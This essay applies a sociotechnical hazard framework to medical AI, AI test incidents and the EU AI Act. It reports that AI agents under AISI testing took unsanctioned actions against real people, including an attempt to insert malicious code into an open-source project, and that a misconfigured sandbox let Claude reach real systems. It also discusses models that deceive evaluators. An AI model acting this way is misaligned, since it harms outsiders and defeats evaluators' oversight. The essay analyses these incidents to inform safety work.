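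The book predates today's AI, so applying its classes to current systems is an inference. Anderson now studies AI in hospitals, but his 2025 paper that comes closest to the book's subject does not cite it.

### Anderson's later work on medical AI

In 2022 Anderson gave a talk called "Domesticating Diagnostic AI" with Hajar Mozaffar, Xiao Yang and Robin Williams, who had been his colleague in DIRC. The *Newsletter* (2026) of Edinburgh's Institute for the Study of Science, Technology and Innovation (ISSTI) includes the talk among those at the institute's annual retreat, and lists Anderson as a co-author of a 2025 evaluation of the National Health Service's AI Lab.

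Sociologists say that people domesticate a technology when they fit it into their own routines. Edinburgh research published in 2024 followed four diagnostic AI projects, two at an early stage and two already spreading. Health professionals judged the tools' performance for themselves and relied on them only where the results had proved trustworthy. Adaptation looks more benign here than in the theory of evolutionary hazards. Radiologists remove a hazard when they learn which results to ignore, unlike nurses who create one by turning a comments box into a message board. The supplier may be unaware of either change.

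*The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) examines how hospitals govern AI tools. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Ganesh interviewed 22 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, mostly radiologists and radiation oncologists. Some hospitals had a committee that tested each tool before use, and others had no policy at all. Volunteers did much of the work. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that the clinician who uses a tool is responsible for what happens to the patient, but they disagreed about who should check that the tool keeps working.

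All but one of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early and have more money, so monitoring at ordinary hospitals may well be worse.

### Boundary hazards: approval marks and test environments

One interview contains a close match for a boundary hazard. A British clinical scientist described a supplier that stressed that its tool had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements for sale. The scientist told a radiologist that the mark did not mean the tool would work on their hospital's data. The radiologist had thought it did, and had already deployed some AI tools.

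The accuracy of these tools depends on their training data, so a tool can perform well on one population and badly on another. A regulator may expect the hospital to check local performance, while the hospital believes the regulator already has. The blank allergy box had the same flaw, since one sign meant different things on either side of a boundary. That example is one person's recollection, though, and Ganesh and colleagues report no harm from it.

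A more dramatic case fits less well. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counted 19 such actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

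The hazard crossed a boundary, and the people on the other side had no say in the test. But the definition describes a hazard that neither side's controls can reach, and AISI controlled the conditions that let this one out. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which developed the model, contrasts this test with some other incidents. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was supposed to have no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and Claude reached real computer systems. As usual in such tests, Claude was running without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, all in tests from the same partner. Its search, which included having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by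 a first scan, found no others as severe.

Here the two organisations' arrangements depended on each other. Removing the safeguards is reasonable if the environment is sealed, and a leak is less dangerous if the safeguards are on. Anthropic's choice, looked at alone, would have seemed like standard practice. The useful check was where the two arrangements met, and either organisation could have done it by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test began.

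### Evolutionary hazards: radiology tools

A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about AI tools that look for bleeding in the brain. When a tool flags a bleed and the radiologist reviewing the scan finds none, the doctor treating the patient can still see the AI's result. Some doctors act on it, and others challenge the radiologist. In one case the British radiologist had heard of, a doctor insisted on calling a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no bleed.

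If the maker intended the tool to help radiologists, using it as a second opinion on their readings was a new use. Ganesh and colleagues do not report this, so the case is only a probable evolutionary hazard. It is also partly a boundary hazard, because the result passed from people trained to read scans to people who were not.

An American radiologist explained why hospitals may not notice such changes. Nobody would expect a radiologist to operate a CT scanner without training, but AI tools arrive one at a time, until a department discovers that it has five and is not tracking the quality of any of them. A hospital that reassesses safety whenever it makes a major change would have had no obvious day to do so.

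Off-label use, in which clinicians use a product for something other than its approved purpose, complicates the theory. Ganesh and colleagues note that long approval times encourage companies to apply in a lower-risk category, expecting clinicians to use the product differently. Because those companies understand how their technology will evolve, Sujan and Felici's explanation of evolutionary hazards, a lack of understanding, fails here. The 2009 explanation, a lack of control, works better. Watching how staff use the tool would help the hospital but would not change the company's incentive.

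One radiation oncologist worried that stricter control could also cause problems, because staff would find ways around a governance committee if it refused too many requests.

### Performativity hazards: shared errors and copied labels

The mistakes AI systems make are the best evidence that they have become alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match about 33% of the time.

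When one model checks another, the check would fail to flag about 600 of every 1,000 questions that both get wrong. Choosing a checking model from a different company helps less than one might hope, because the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

These results only partly fit the theory of performativity hazards. They show uniformity, but the theory is about how a community becomes uniform through the links it makes. Models could share errors before users form any links, because their developers train them on similar data.

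Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a hypothetical scenario that is closer to the full process, in which welfare departments use AI agents that share assessments of citizens. One agent classifies a person as high-risk, and others adopt the label until it looks like a consensus. The agents agree because they share designs, training data and criteria, so their agreement is poor evidence that the label is right. The remaining human supervisors are short of time and learn to trust the label.

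The prediction then starts to create evidence that seems to support it. Heavier surveillance of a neighbourhood uncovers more infractions, which seem to justify the surveillance. Citizens who distrust the system apply for less help, and officials read the fall in applications as a fall in need and cut the budget. This feedback resembles MacKenzie's account of finance more closely than the shared errors do. Darius and colleagues base part of the scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, but the network of interacting agents is hypothetical.

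Cost may be pushing medical AI towards uniformity. According to ISSTI, Williams told a conference in Beijing in November 2025 that stand-alone tools had proved expensive to develop, introduce and validate. This gives suppliers and hospitals a reason to standardise and use shared platforms. If most hospitals in a region chose the same platform, they could end up with the same tools and the same point of failure. But they might also be able to afford proper testing for the first time, so the platform could still be safer.

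### Hazards inside a model

A model that learned during training to deceive its evaluators would be hazardous before any organisation adopted it. Anderson and Felici's scheme does little to help an analyst find out whether a model has learned to do this.

*Unsafe at any AUC* offers a possible defence. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject questions about risk "from AI" when those questions distract from how components interact in real systems. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of model performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score, even on a test of safety or alignment, describes a component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, nobody told the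 pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

This is a strong argument against treating a good score as proof of safety, but it does not show that what happens inside the component is unimportant. In the AISI incident, what happened inside the agent may have mattered a good deal. Axios reported in August that AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it did believe that, the fault might have been mainly in the set-up, but if it understood that it was attacking real people, the fault was at least partly in the model. A study of the organisations involved could not tell the two cases apart.

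The scheme can still help an analyst study the causes and consequences of deception. A company decides what to reward in training, and a deceptive model needs connections to do much damage, which makes boundary hazards more important. But the analyst would need other methods to detect deception.

### More exact methods since 2012

The recent paper *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* supplies the procedure that the three classes lack by turning each known pattern of failure into a requirement that a regulator could impose. (SOTEC stands for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk.) Its example is a swarm of robots working in a public cloakroom. The robots' sensors may fail to locate people who are not carrying a Bluetooth phone. The corresponding requirement is to test the system and restrict its use to conditions in which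 it works, perhaps by keeping people without a smartphone out of the area. In another pattern, an algorithm makes the robots move more smoothly but delays their emergency stops. Two analysts with this list would probably agree more often than two with only the definition of an evolutionary hazard.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses incident reports instead. It defines sociotechnical failure modes broadly, as the ways a system, its creators, its users or society harm somebody or put them at risk. Real incidents give the categories a firmer basis than examples chosen to illustrate them. But the method can only be used after something has failed, and public reports rarely show how a system's components worked.

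A third approach puts the organisation into the risk equation. The traditional expression is a list of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and its possible consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, add a term for socio-technical alignment, which measures how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together:

R = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequences)}

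STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. An analyst would estimate STA from factors such as how clearly the system communicates its limits, how competent its operators are and how strong the organisation's safety culture is.

Flehmig and colleagues use a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen as their case study. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data. Both appear to reduce risk under the traditional equation, but Flehmig and colleagues point out that a monitor could increase risk if nobody has explained it properly or if it contradicts the operators' own judgement.

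The qualitative point is convincing, but the variable needs more work. Flehmig and colleagues assign no values to it in the case study, and they acknowledge that the study does not formally validate it. If STA is a simple multiplier, it can at most double the risk, yet the surgery that switched pharmacies increased its risk fivefold without changing the software. Using STA could also count the same thing twice, because an engineer who measures how often operators miss a warning in real working conditions has already included the effect of their poor training in the likelihood.

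### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers parts of all three classes. It places most duties on *providers*, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on *deployers*, who use one in their work. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems for screening job applicants.

| Rule | What it covers | What it misses |
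|---|---|---|
| Article 25, value chain | An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information they will share. | Gradual changes that nobody decides to make, and harm to outsiders who have no contract with either party |
| Article 26, deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. | Uses that the instructions do not anticipate, and risks visible only across many deployers |
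| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. | Habits that deployers do not record, and similar failures in rival providers' systems |
| Article 3(65), systemic risk | The definition covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. | Dependence on a shared system that is less capable |

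The rules on high-risk systems are not yet in full effect. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 72 depends on the same classification, so it will have little practical effect before those dates. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, August 2026).

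Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing evolutionary hazards because it identifies who becomes responsible when a technology's purpose changes. It works best when an organisation changes that purpose deliberately, but the doctor who demanded a midnight phone call had not formally changed the purpose of anything. A hospital may also prefer not to record a new use if adopting it would make the hospital a provider.

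Article 72 answers a question that Ganesh's interviewees could not, since it makes the provider responsible for monitoring. But the provider needs data from hospitals, and a department that is not tracking its five tools has little to send. One American radiologist said that their hospital, for lack of resources, trusted suppliers to report on performance. Under such an arrangement, each side could end up waiting for the other's figures. (The Act does not bind American or British hospitals as deployers unless they use the system's output in the EU.)

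The Act goes further than Anderson and Felici on hazards inside a model. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce any systemic risks they find. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, those risks include problems of controlling a model and aligning it with human intent.

Performativity hazards receive the least attention. The definition of systemic risk is limited to general-purpose models with exceptional capabilities, so the ten hospitals' record system would not count, however completely the region depended on it. Even when a model is covered, its own provider assesses it, and could do so thoroughly without discovering that it makes the same mistakes as a competitor's. The Commission can evaluate models from several companies and is well placed to compare their errors, but the definition does not oblige it to.
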